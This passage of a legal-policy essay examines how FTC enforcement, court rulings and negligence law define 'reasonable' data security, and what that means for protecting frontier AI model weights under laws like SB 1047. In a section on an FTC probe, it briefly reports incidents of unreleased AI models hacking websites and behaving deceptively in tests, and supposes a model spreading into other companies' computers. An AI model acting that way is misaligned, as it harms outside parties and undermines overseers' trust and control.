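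The judges held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. Some cases will be close, and the Constitution does not require the law to eliminate them. The judges cited a 1913 criminal antitrust case in which Justice Holmes accepted that sometimes "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" a matter of degree.

Wyndham was not a close case. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points and no encryption at all for certain customer files. After the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have known that a court might find against it. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in the complaint, and in 2006 it had brought a very similar case against CardSystems. The judges compared the two complaints and found that every allegation against CardSystems had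 a close match in the Wyndham complaint.

The judges agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's consent orders were little use for learning what Section 5 requires, because they admit no liability and mostly concern what one company must do in future. They also doubted that an ordinary company in 2008 would have known to read FTC complaints.

A frontier developer would have no earlier cases about weight security to guide it. The most damaging fact against Wyndham was that hackers had already breached it. A similar history could hardly arise with weights, because a developer permanently loses control of them the first time they are stolen, though a failed break-in or a theft from a competitor might serve as a warning instead. But RAND's lists and the EU's Code of Practice now describe careful protection in more detail than the FTC's guidebook did, and the court relied on that guidebook even though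 it did not present any particular practice as required by Section 5.

### LabMD and the two experts

LabMD tested samples for cancer. Around 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program made a documents folder available to anyone on a network with two to five million users at a time. One 1,718-page file in the folder contained the names, birth dates, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people.

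In February 2008 a security company called Tiversa found and downloaded the file. Tiversa then tried to sell LabMD its services, claiming falsely that the file had spread across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC's 2013 complaint went beyond LimeWire and alleged that LabMD had failed to provide reasonable security overall. It listed seven failings: LabMD had no comprehensive security program, did not use measures such as penetration tests to find weaknesses, let employees see data they did not need, trained them too little, had lax rules on passwords and logins, ran outdated operating systems, and did too little to prevent or detect unauthorized access. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anyone was harmed or likely to be. The agency's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016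 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security program. The order was to last at least 20 years.

The order called for a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit tested this wording with a hypothetical in which the FTC asks a court to hold LabMD in contempt because its program lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonably designed program does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order never mentions x, so the judge cannot use its text to decide which expert is right. Because contempt requires clear and convincing evidence, the FTC has to lose.

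If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the judge would add x to the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC might then ask for y, and later z. The court would end up managing LabMD's business according to the FTC's wishes.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about whether limiting outgoing data helps protect model weights. A developer accused of lacking such limits could therefore find a well-qualified witness who thought them useless.

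The penalties explain why the court was so strict. In 2018, a company that disobeyed a final FTC order could owe up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation, which comes to about $15 million over a year. The Supreme Court had warned the FTC in a 1965 advertising case that orders with such consequences must be clear from the start.

### Why the two rulings fit together

The thought experiment does not rule out negligence findings, since courts choose between disagreeing experts in almost every negligence case. In a negligence trial, the court decides whether a company's past conduct was careless, and the plaintiff usually has to show only that this is more likely than not. A general duty can therefore support a finding that the company broke the law. In a contempt hearing, however, the court decides whether the company disobeyed an order, so the order must have told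 the company what to do.

The Eleventh Circuit assumed without deciding that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but it still rejected the FTC's order. It indicated that if the complaint had been only about LimeWire, the FTC could have obtained a narrow and easily enforceable order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

The opinion also describes how a general word can turn into a list. Congress thought it impossible to write out every unfair practice, so it left the FTC to establish them case by case. Once a case establishes that a practice is unfair, that practice is in effect added to the statute. This works only if each case produces a ruling that identifies a definite practice, and a settlement produces no such ruling. The great majority of the FTC's security cases have ended in settlement, so they have added far fewer practices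 to the statute than their number would suggest.

The courts do differ on one point. The Third Circuit had left open whether the statute's three conditions were the only ones, but the Eleventh Circuit held that harm to consumers is not enough and that an unfair practice must also offend a well-established policy in a statute, the Constitution or the common law (law made by judges). It thought the FTC was applying the common law of negligence. In *The Eleventh Circuit Limits the FTC's Authority to Challenge Practices as "Unfair"*, Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki (2018), three lawyers at a firm that represents companies, pointed out that companies could then use the defences available in negligence cases. For example, the FTC might have to link a specific careless act to the harm. That would be difficult after a theft of weights, where the harm may come years later and from someone other than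 the thief.

### What a state could have obtained under SB 1047

SB 1047's security clause resembles the order that failed in LabMD. Both even use the same three adjectives, "administrative, technical, and physical".

| | FTC's order to LabMD | SB 1047's security clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must have | A program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | "Reasonable" protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification |
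| What sets the level | The company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of the data | The risks associated with the model, including from advanced persistent threats |
| Whom it binds | One company, after a finding against it | Every covered developer, in advance |
| Maximum penalty | $41,484 per violation or per day (2018) | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or theft or threatened public safety |

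The resemblance does not make the clause invalid, because Wyndham's case shows that a statute can impose a duty this general. The difficulty would have been deciding what a court could do to a developer that breached that duty.

A developer facing penalties under SB 1047 would have had a better fair-notice argument than Wyndham's. Under the FTC Act, a company that breaches the general ban on unfair practices usually receives an order first and faces penalties only if it disobeys. SB 1047 left out that step, and its penalty caps were high even for a first violation. The Third Circuit noted that courts may review a civil statute with "quasi-criminal penalties" more strictly, and it did not know what remedy Wyndham faced.

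The vagueness argument would still probably have failed in a plain case, such as weights on a server with a default password. It might even have failed in hard cases, because the test requires only that a company could foresee that a court might find against it, and a developer could tell from a clause naming advanced persistent threats that a court might expect a great deal. A developer that had protected its weights well and still lost them to a foreign government would have done better to argue that its protections were reasonable.

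The attorney general could also have asked a court for a general injunction ordering the developer to maintain reasonable protections. The Eleventh Circuit would have refused to enforce that order, but a California court would have applied California law, which is less settled. In *Gelfand v. O'Haver* (1948), the California Supreme Court considered a music studio in a Los Angeles house where bands and singers practised from early morning until late at night, with the windows open and no soundproofing. The trial judge had ordered the owners to stop creating a nuisance by "unnecessary, unreasonable and injurious methods of operation". The owners argued that the order was too vague, but the Supreme Court upheld it because the judge's findings showed what was wrong and people who run music studios presumably know how to fix it. The court also quoted with approval an earlier decision about a laundry,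 which held that an order can be valid even though people may disagree about which noises are loud. That is close to the opposite of the reasoning about the two experts.

More recent California decisions are stricter. Under the California Court of Appeal's *People ex rel. Dept. of Transportation v. Maldonado* (2001), an injunction must be definite enough for the defendant to know how to behave and for a court to determine whether the defendant has disobeyed. In that case, which concerned a rooftop billboard, the court was willing to read the order together with the statute and earlier cases to find that certainty. But in *Order to Show Cause Re* (2025), a tentative ruling, Los Angeles judge Tamzarian found a proposed injunction too vague and quoted a 2021 appeal decision that courts may not issue a broad injunction simply to obey the law. In *Preovolos v. Preovolos* (2022), the California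 Court of Appeal reversed an order of that type that concerned ethical rules.

Much depends on how exact the underlying law is. In 2020 a trial court prohibited Uber and Lyft from misclassifying their drivers as independent contractors in violation of a state statute. The order survived an appeal, as the California Court of Appeal recounts in *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases*. That statute contained a three-part test for who is an employee. SB 1047's clause had no such test, so an order that repeated it would have depended on the court's findings for its meaning, as the music studio's did. If the court had found that an engineer acting alone could copy the weights and that nobody kept a register of copies, "reasonable protections" would have been clear enough about those two faults. But the developer would have learned almost nothing from the phrase about how to stop a foreign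 intelligence service, which nobody in the industry is known to be able to do reliably.

The safest injunction would have prohibited the specific fault, for example by forbidding the developer to let any employee copy the weights without a second person's approval. The court could also have combined the general duty with specific examples. According to Justia's summary of a 2020 case against the website HomeAdvisor, an appeal court found an advertising injunction definite enough because it gave specific examples of what the company could and could not broadcast.

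SB 1047 would have given courts another way to issue specific orders, because it required each developer's protocol to be detailed enough for an outsider to check. A court could have ordered the developer to follow its own protocol, and the two experts would then have been arguing about whether the protocol mentioned x. But if it did not, the state would have had to prove at trial that reasonable protection required x before a court could add it to an order.

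Courts have less room under the framework laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since. In the billboard case, the trial court had also required the owner to get the state's permission before displaying any advertisement. The appeal court struck out that requirement because the statute required no permit for some advertisements, and courts cannot override a statute's express terms. A developer could make a similar argument against an order to adopt a control that it did not commit to in its framework, since none of the three laws requires any particular control.

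The order's wording may also affect how soon it takes effect. According to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief supporting Uber and Lyft, an appeal in California automatically suspends a preliminary injunction that tells a company to do something, but not one that tells it to stop. An order to install a new access system might therefore have no effect for months while the developer appealed, whereas an order to stop making copies without approval would be more likely to stay in force.

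### How far each ruling reaches

The Wyndham ruling came before any trial, so the judges took the FTC's allegations as true and did not decide whether the company's security was unfair. No court ever decided that, because Wyndham settled in December 2015. The ruling binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands.

The LabMD ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In practice it reaches further, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any federal circuit where it does business, and a frontier developer does business in all of them. Royall and colleagues noted that the FTC had used nearly the same wording in its security orders since the early 2000s, and that each order ran for 20 years, so the ruling cast doubt on all of them. The FTC later made its standard order more specific.

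Neither ruling decides what a state court may do under a state's own statute. But the due-process requirement of fair notice also binds the states, so a state court would have to take that part of both opinions seriously.

Later courts have mostly let the general duty stand. In 2019 a federal judge in Atlanta, bound by Eleventh Circuit precedent, let consumers suing Equifax over its 2017 data breach rely on Section 5 as a source of the company's duty. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho, in the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava, held that the agency did not have to show that an unfair practice also violated some other law or policy. That holding is hard to reconcile with the LabMD opinion.

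### Does the end of Chevron deference matter?

From 1984 to 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. Security Boulevard's *Supreme Court Ruling May Question FTC Authority to Regulate Privacy and Security* (2024) suggests that the decision puts the FTC's power over data security in doubt, and describes the Wyndham ruling as supporting the agency's broad authority to interpret the law.

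The Third Circuit's Wyndham ruling did not rest on deference to the FTC. Wyndham had argued so persistently against deference that the judges decided for themselves what "unfair" means, as the Supreme Court now tells every court to do, and they found that it could cover bad security. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, readings that courts upheld under Chevron remain in effect, so even a ruling that had rested on deference would not lapse automatically.

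If anything, the change makes the fair-notice defence harder to win. Companies could demand "ascertainable certainty" when a court deferred to an agency's reading of a statute. If courts no longer defer, a company is entitled only to notice of the statute itself, and Wyndham lost under that test.

However, the Supreme Court allowed that some statutes give an agency discretion, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* explains that Chevron never covered discretion that Congress had expressly delegated. Section 5 may well be such a statute, because Congress deliberately left the FTC to develop the meaning of "unfair". A court that agreed might give weight to the FTC's judgment about security, and a company could then argue again that it was owed a clearer warning.

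The loss of deference would matter most if the FTC tried to use Section 5 in a new way. Kelley Drye's *Farewell to the two-step* raises that possibility for any effort to expand the agency's authority, which would include a case over stolen model weights. The FTC would have to persuade a court, without any presumption in its favour, that losing a file of numbers containing no customer details was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

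*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on agency procedure and does not govern how state courts treat state agencies' interpretations of law. In the billboard case, the California court gave "great weight" to the transport department's interpretation of the advertising law. If SB 1047 had become law, courts might have given similar weight to the yearly guidance it required from the state's Government Operations Agency, and the published guidance would have weakened developers' claims that they had no warning.

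## How did the FTC turn "reasonable" into specific requirements?

No US statute lists the security measures that companies in general must have. *New and improved* (Townes, 2020) explains that the FTC cannot make substantive data security rules for most companies. Instead, the agency has brought cases one at a time under Section 5 and settled nearly all of them. Together, more than twenty years of complaints and settlements now come fairly close to a list of what "reasonable" security requires.

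### How a case becomes a requirement

In its first data-security cases, the FTC accused companies of deception because their privacy policies claimed to protect customers' data but their security was poor. In 2005 it brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores, alleging that poor security was itself an unfair practice, without accusing the company of deception. Thieves had used BJ's customers' card details to make counterfeit cards, and the company faced about $13 million in outstanding claims, according to the FTC's announcement. Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* describes the case as the first to rest on unfairness alone.

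The FTC's complaint alleged that BJ's did not encrypt card data, left it in files that anyone could open with a default user name and password, did not secure its wireless networks, kept the data for up to 30 days after it stopped needing it, and did too little to detect intruders. BJ's settled without admitting to breaking the law, and no judge ruled on any of the five allegations. Kelley Drye nevertheless told its clients that BJ's "was found to have violated the FTC Act".

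The firm was wrong about the law, but companies' lawyers tend to treat these settlements like rulings. They read the complaints to learn which practices to avoid and the orders to learn which security measures to have. The FTC encourages this. Its 2015 guide for businesses, *Start with Security*, draws ten lessons from more than 50 of its cases. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices* reports that the agency also published security advice for web-hosting customers when it settled with GoDaddy, a web-hosting company. Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder* calls another recent order a "succinct list" of what the FTC considers reasonable.

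### Is this a kind of common law?

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the FTC's settlements work much like judge-made law. Courts had decided almost none of the agency's privacy cases, but companies followed the settlements because the FTC publishes its complaints and orders and is fairly consistent. Lawyers compare a new complaint with older ones as they would compare court decisions. At first the FTC held companies to their own promises, but over the years it came to expect a minimum from everyone, and parts of a general standard became detailed enough to resemble rules. This fits well with Kaplow's account of how a standard acquires its content, except that the content comes from the FTC, which is the prosecutor in these cases, and not from a neutral judge.

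Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, rejects the comparison because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and no court has tested its reasoning. Companies also have strong reasons to sign. The FTC can demand documents before any judge has looked at its claim, whereas a private plaintiff must first show that the claim is plausible. A company that fights the case inside the agency can end up appealing to the same commissioners who approved the complaint. Sperry quotes former commissioner Joshua Wright, who observed in 2013 that for nearly twenty years the commissioners had sided with their own staff in every such appeal.

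Sperry's best argument is that a settlement never establishes that a company did enough, whereas court rulings for defendants show where liability stops. Even a business that adopts every measure in its own settlement order has no assurance that the FTC will consider its security adequate after a breach.

Solove and Hartzog's description is accurate enough for a lawyer guessing whom the FTC will sue next. It is less useful for predicting how a judge would rule, since the judges in the Wyndham case gave the consent orders little weight.

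The FTC has occasionally published its reasons for dropping a case. In August 2015 it closed an investigation of Morgan Stanley, where an employee had moved clients' data to a personal website. The agency's letter credited the firm with limiting employees to the data they needed, monitoring the size and frequency of transfers, and banning flash drives. The employee got the data because the firm had misconfigured the access controls on a narrow set of reports. An AI developer could cite that letter in its defense if a bribed engineer copied the weights through one badly configured server.

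But ten months later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Morgan Stanley $1 million over the same theft, under a standard very similar to the FTC's. The SEC's rule required policies "reasonably designed" to protect customers' records, and the agency found that the firm had not tested the controls that failed.

### Where "administrative, technical, and physical" came from

The phrase that SB 1047 used for model weights originated in the regulation of banks and lenders. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial regulators to set standards for "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" to protect customers' records. The SEC's rule and the FTC's Safeguards Rule both resulted from this Act. The Safeguards Rule covers financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. From 2003 it required each of them to have a written, "reasonably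 designed" security program with appropriate safeguards of all three kinds, as Alston & Bird summarizes it.

The Safeguards Rule did not apply to BJ's, which sold groceries, but the order BJ's signed, the FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005), used the rule's language. The later order against LabMD repeated it. Wording that Congress wrote for financial records thus came to apply to shops and medical laboratories.

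The BJ's order was also much vaguer than the complaint. The FTC had complained about unencrypted card data, default passwords and open wireless networks, but the order mentioned none of these. It required BJ's to assess its risks, adopt "reasonable safeguards" against them, and test and adjust those safeguards. Every two years for 20 years, an outside professional had to certify that the program gave "reasonable assurance" of security. For a long time, therefore, companies learned more about what the FTC wanted from its complaints than from its orders.

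### What changed after 2018

LabMD's court victory in 2018 made it risky for the FTC to keep using its old order language. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, announced three changes to the agency's data security orders and cited seven orders from 2019 that already included them.

The orders now named specific safeguards aimed at the problems in the complaint, such as yearly training, access controls, software updates and encryption. They also tightened the outside assessments. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and could not withhold documents from the FTC by claiming certain legal privileges, and the agency could reject an assessor every two years. Finally, companies had to present their security program to the board and have a senior officer certify compliance every year.

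The FTC's orders named different measures for different companies. Alston & Bird's *FTC Blog Post Highlights Efforts to Strengthen Data Security Orders* (2020) uses the Equifax order as its example for software updates. Hackers had entered Equifax through software the company had failed to update. Townes describes seven measures in the order against InfoTrax, which ran systems for marketing companies. They included deleting data the company no longer needed, dividing up its network and detecting unknown file uploads.

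The table compares the BJ's order with *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, an order the FTC completed in June 2026 against a company that sells software to schools.

| | BJ's Wholesale Club, 2005 | Illuminate Education, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | A program "reasonably designed to protect" personal information | A program that "protects" personal information, with a list of minimum contents |
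| Logins | No specific measure | Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, without codes sent by phone or text message |
| Encryption | No specific measure | Required for databases of personal information, in storage and in transit |
| Staff who no longer need access | No specific measure | Access ends within 30 days |
| Testing | "Regular testing or monitoring" | Scans for weaknesses every four months and a penetration test every year |
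| Outside assessor | Explains how the safeguards are appropriate | Must cite specific evidence and cannot rely mainly on management's word |
| Certification by an officer | None | Every year |
| Length | 20 years | 10 years |

Lawyers criticized the new orders. Sperry pointed out that they still contained no legal analysis, so a company could see what Equifax had to do but not why the law required it. Each list also began with the words "at a minimum", which leaves the FTC free to ask for more. The law firm Covington warned on its blog, Inside Privacy, that companies would find it harder to discuss their weaknesses candidly if the FTC could later read the assessor's papers. *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the new orders were no better than the old ones.

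The new form answers the objection that defeated the LabMD order. If Illuminate let its staff log in with codes sent by text message, the FTC could point to the sentence that forbids it, and a court would not have to choose between two experts. Some of the listed requirements are still open to argument. The order calls for "properly configured firewalls", for instance, and two experts could disagree about whether a configuration is proper. It also says that each safeguard must be based on the volume and sensitivity of the data at risk, which is in effect a reasonableness standard.

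The order also lets Illuminate keep the list current by replacing the required form of multi-factor authentication with another widely used one that is at least as secure, if the FTC approves in writing. A statute on model weights could copy this, but the agency responsible would need enough technical staff to answer such requests.

### Two recent cases

The Illuminate case clearly shows the connection between a company's failings and the FTC's remedies. According to the FTC's December 2025 announcement of the proposed settlement, a hacker got into the company's databases in December 2021 with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, and reached the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health information. A contractor had warned Illuminate about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach, and the company stored students' data in plain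 text until at least January 2022. Illuminate took nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach.

The order addresses each of these facts. Illuminate must end a person's access within 30 days after they stop needing it, encrypt the databases, promptly fix serious weaknesses and not misstate how quickly it will report a breach. It must also delete data it does not need. The FTC modified the order after public comments, and both commissioners approved it. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. If the FTC sued over a theft of weights by a former engineer whose login still worked, it could copy the 30-day limit from this order.

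The FTC's case against GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, shows that a complaint can reveal what the agency expects. *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* alleged that in September 2020 the company could see only about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it eventually found on its systems. In late 2019, GoDaddy had 30,000 servers running operating systems that no longer received security updates. An intruder entered in October 2019 and stayed for six months without setting off any alarm. In a later breach, an intruder used stolen credentials to request data on 1.2 million customers.

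The FTC used GoDaddy's own policies as evidence against it. The company required its teams to install critical updates within 30 days but had no central way to check whether they had. It also required security logs to be kept for a year but sometimes kept them for only a week. A frontier developer's published framework could similarly be used as evidence that the developer knew what careful protection involved.

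The wording of the complaint limits its value as precedent, however. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy's practices, "taken individually or together", failed to provide reasonable security. It listed eight groups of failings, including the lack of multi-factor authentication and of software that detects altered files. This leaves unclear whether a company with failings in only one group would have broken the law. GoDaddy settled, and the FTC made the order final in 2025, so no judge ruled on that question.

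### The Safeguards Rule before and after its list

The Safeguards Rule is the nearest thing to an experiment comparing flexible standards with enumerated controls, because the FTC applied a flexible text to lenders for almost two decades and then added a list of specific requirements. The 2003 version required companies to put someone in charge of security, assess their risks, adopt and test safeguards, supervise their contractors and keep their security program up to date, but it did not require any particular technology.

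The FTC began reviewing the Safeguards Rule in 2016, proposed changes in 2019 and adopted them on October 27, 2021. It borrowed much of the new text from New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, according to JD Supra's *FTC Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021). Sullivan & Cromwell's *The Federal Trade Commission's Updated Safeguards Rule* (2021) lists the additions, including access controls, a data inventory, encryption, authentication, secure disposal and an incident response plan. A single "Qualified Individual" must run the security program and report to the board. Companies that do not monitor their systems continuously must have a penetration test every year and look for weaknesses every six months.

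The agency's two main stated reasons were to protect the public better from breaches and, as it explained in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), to give companies more guidance on how to build parts of a security program. Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented in the three-to-two vote, arguing that the FTC had no good evidence that the flexible rule had failed. They also thought that a detailed list might lead companies to spend money on compliance that would have done more good elsewhere, and that smaller firms would find it hardest to pay.

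The majority partly accommodated the last objection. A company with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers does not need a written risk assessment, regular penetration tests, an incident plan or yearly board reports. It still needs encryption and multi-factor authentication. The FTC evidently thought that companies of any size should have those two, but that small ones could skip the exempted duties, which mostly need specialist staff or paperwork. An exemption based on the number of employees or customers would make little sense in a law on weights, because a start-up with forty employees could own a model as dangerous as Google's.

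Even the two firmest requirements have exceptions. If encryption is not feasible, the Qualified Individual may approve another effective control. The same person may also approve, in writing, an alternative to multi-factor authentication that is about as secure. The rule still requires a security program appropriate to the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC therefore added a list of requirements to the general standard, and let companies depart from some of them if a named person took responsibility.

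We can't tell which version of the rule prevented more breaches. Lenders had no duty to report breaches to the FTC until May 2024, so there is no comparable count from the years under the flexible version. The agency was also adding similar measures to its consent orders at the same time.

Turning "reasonable" into a list of required controls can take many years. The FTC complained about unencrypted data in the BJ's case in 2005, but encryption became compulsory for lenders only in June 2023, when it was hardly controversial. The agency had postponed that deadline by six months, partly because companies could not find enough qualified security staff. The Illuminate consent order, which the FTC could write for one company without a rulemaking, was stricter than the 2021 rule, which was less than five years old. Unlike the rule, the order excludes text-message codes from multi-factor authentication.

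Lists of required controls written for one industry can also change what "reasonable" means in others. In *The FTC's Strengthened Safeguards Rule and the Evolving Landscape of Reasonable Data Security*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues (2021) predicted a "far-reaching ripple effect" beyond the companies the rule covers. The flexible version of the rule had a similar effect after 2003, when the FTC copied it into its orders against companies like BJ's. If Congress or a state required defense contractors to use particular controls to protect model weights, a court might later expect the same controls of other developers.

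### Could the FTC bring a case over stolen weights?

The FTC is already investigating frontier developers. In September 2026 a senior official described an industry-wide probe into the dangers AI might pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concerned possible consumer protection violations.

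On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

Most of the incidents that prompted the demands involved unreleased models hacking websites or behaving deceptively in tests, not theft of a model. But a company answering questions about its security incidents and safeguards might well have to explain how it protects its weights.

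If weights were stolen, the FTC would have to show that the developer's poor security caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The developer's own loss does not count, and its customers might lose nothing, because the weights are not their data and the service would keep running. The injury would have to come from what somebody did with the stolen model, such as using it to defraud people. If the thief also took customers' conversations, the FTC would have an ordinary data-security case.

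The GoDaddy complaint helps the FTC somewhat here, because the agency counted harm that the intruders were likely to cause later and harm to people who merely visited websites that GoDaddy hosted, most of whom did not know of its role. So the victims need not be the developer's customers. People defrauded with a stolen model could hardly have avoided the injury by choosing a different chatbot.

The word "likely" is the bigger difficulty. In a case against D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras, a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone harmed by the alleged flaws, and the judge saw "a mere possibility of injury at best". A case filed soon after a theft of weights, before anyone had used them, would have the same weakness. The most frightening uses of stolen weights, such as help with a biological weapon, are also the hardest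 to call likely. In the LabMD litigation, the FTC argued that a practice could be unfair if the possible harm was large, even if its probability was low. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that reading of "likely" in 2016, when it put the agency's order on hold.

The theft alone would probably not be enough for the FTC to win a Section 5 case in most courts. The agency would have a fair case if criminals had begun to use the stolen model against the public and the developer had neglected a cheap, familiar safeguard such as multi-factor authentication. If the developer had such safeguards in place and lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service, the FTC would also have to show that the harm outweighed the possibly enormous cost of much stronger security.

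Deception would be easier to prove than unfairness because it does not require substantial injury. GoDaddy faced both claims, the deception claim because it had advertised "award-winning security". If a developer said that no employee could copy its weights alone when in fact any engineer could, the FTC would need to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot based on how well its developer protects the weights, but a hospital or bank paying for a private version of the model might care a lot. A developer could avoid this risk by saying nothing about its weights, but state laws now require the largest developers to publish something.

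A settlement could avoid the question of injury. The FTC's orders can go beyond the conduct in the complaint if the extra duties are reasonably related to it, and a company may agree to more than a judge would impose. Suppose the agency accused a developer of letting an unreleased model get into other companies' computers. The order might well require the developer to keep a register of the model's copies, restrict who can run it and log every access, which would also protect the weights from thieves. Other developers' lawyers would then probably advise their clients to adopt the same measures, even though no court had ruled that Section 5 protects model weights.

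## How do courts judge reasonableness after a security failure?

The FTC can settle a case without a ruling on what "reasonable" means, but a court deciding a negligence case has to rule on it. The court usually weighs the cost of a missing precaution against the harm it would have prevented and looks at what the rest of the industry does, two methods American judges developed in maritime cases.

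### A barge and two tugboats

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, the barge broke loose and struck a tanker, and it sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He reduced the question to three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

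B < P × L

Under Judge Learned Hand's negligence formula, if a barge has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $1,000. The owner should therefore pay $300 for an attendant who would prevent it. Hand put no numbers into the formula, but he concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours. In the Wyndham case, the Third Circuit read the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices as requiring a similar comparison of costs and expected harm.

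In 1928 the tugboats *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs' only radios belonged to the crew and did not work. According to the student guide Casebriefs, four other tugs on the same route avoided the storm because they had radios. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could say that it had done what nearly everyone did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the owner liable anyway, writing that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a new device and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

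A frontier developer therefore could not escape liability by showing that its competitors guard their weights just as badly. Custom is still strong evidence, though it helps plaintiffs more than defendants. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a working group of a nonprofit legal institute, proposes that a company that ignored a customary control should lose unless it can justify the omission. It could do so by showing that the custom was foolish, that its own risks were smaller, that it had an equally good substitute, or that the control cost at least as much as it was worth. Following the custom helps a company less than ignoring it hurts, because the whole industry may have lagged.

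The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American negligence law, gives a reason to distrust industry custom when the people at risk are strangers, who cannot push an industry towards better habits by taking their business elsewhere as customers can. Most people whom a stolen model might harm would be strangers to the developer, so a court should rely less on developers' usual practices.

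Proving a custom among so few companies would be hard. In the tugboat case, Hand thought there was no real custom about radios, since only some tugs had them. In a later case about the Staten Island Ferry, a federal court declined to infer an industry custom from the practice of a single comparable operator. A plaintiff who showed that Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to its weights would prove only that the control is feasible.

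Feasibility may not be enough, however. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a company sued its marketing provider after a breach and lost because it offered no evidence of the standards ordinarily used in the provider's industry. State laws now require developers to publish frameworks that could supply some of that evidence in cases about weights, except where the developers have redacted them.

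### Two banks and a second signature

Courts have applied a test similar to negligence to online banking, where one federal appeals court ruled against a bank in 2012 and another ruled for a bank in 2014. Normally a bank bears the loss from a payment its customer did not authorize. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, the customer bears the loss if the two agreed on a security procedure that was "a commercially reasonable method of providing security against unauthorized payment orders" (quoted by the law firm Dorsey, 2012) and the bank followed it in good faith. When deciding whether a procedure was commercially reasonable, judges must consider the customer's wishes and circumstances, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

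Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who knew the answers to Patco Construction's security questions made six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26 from the Maine building firm. The bank's software had flagged each one as unusually "high-risk", according to the court's opinion as quoted in Mondaq's *Customers Recover Losses in Bank Security Breaches*, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. Patco lost more than $345,000.

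The bank had bought good technology but configured it badly. Bernstein Shur's *Revived suit over bank security measures potentially opens door to more cases* (2012) reports that it asked the security questions for every electronic transaction over $1. Customers therefore typed their answers constantly, which gave malicious software on a customer's computer many chances to record them. The trial judge ruled for the bank, but the First Circuit reversed in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) and sent the case back to decide what duties Patco itself had.

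The bank lost on this point even though its authentication technology "fully complied" with the federal guidelines for online banking, as Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) notes. A developer could make the same mistake with a list of controls for weights if it logged every access, as the list required, but had nobody read the logs.

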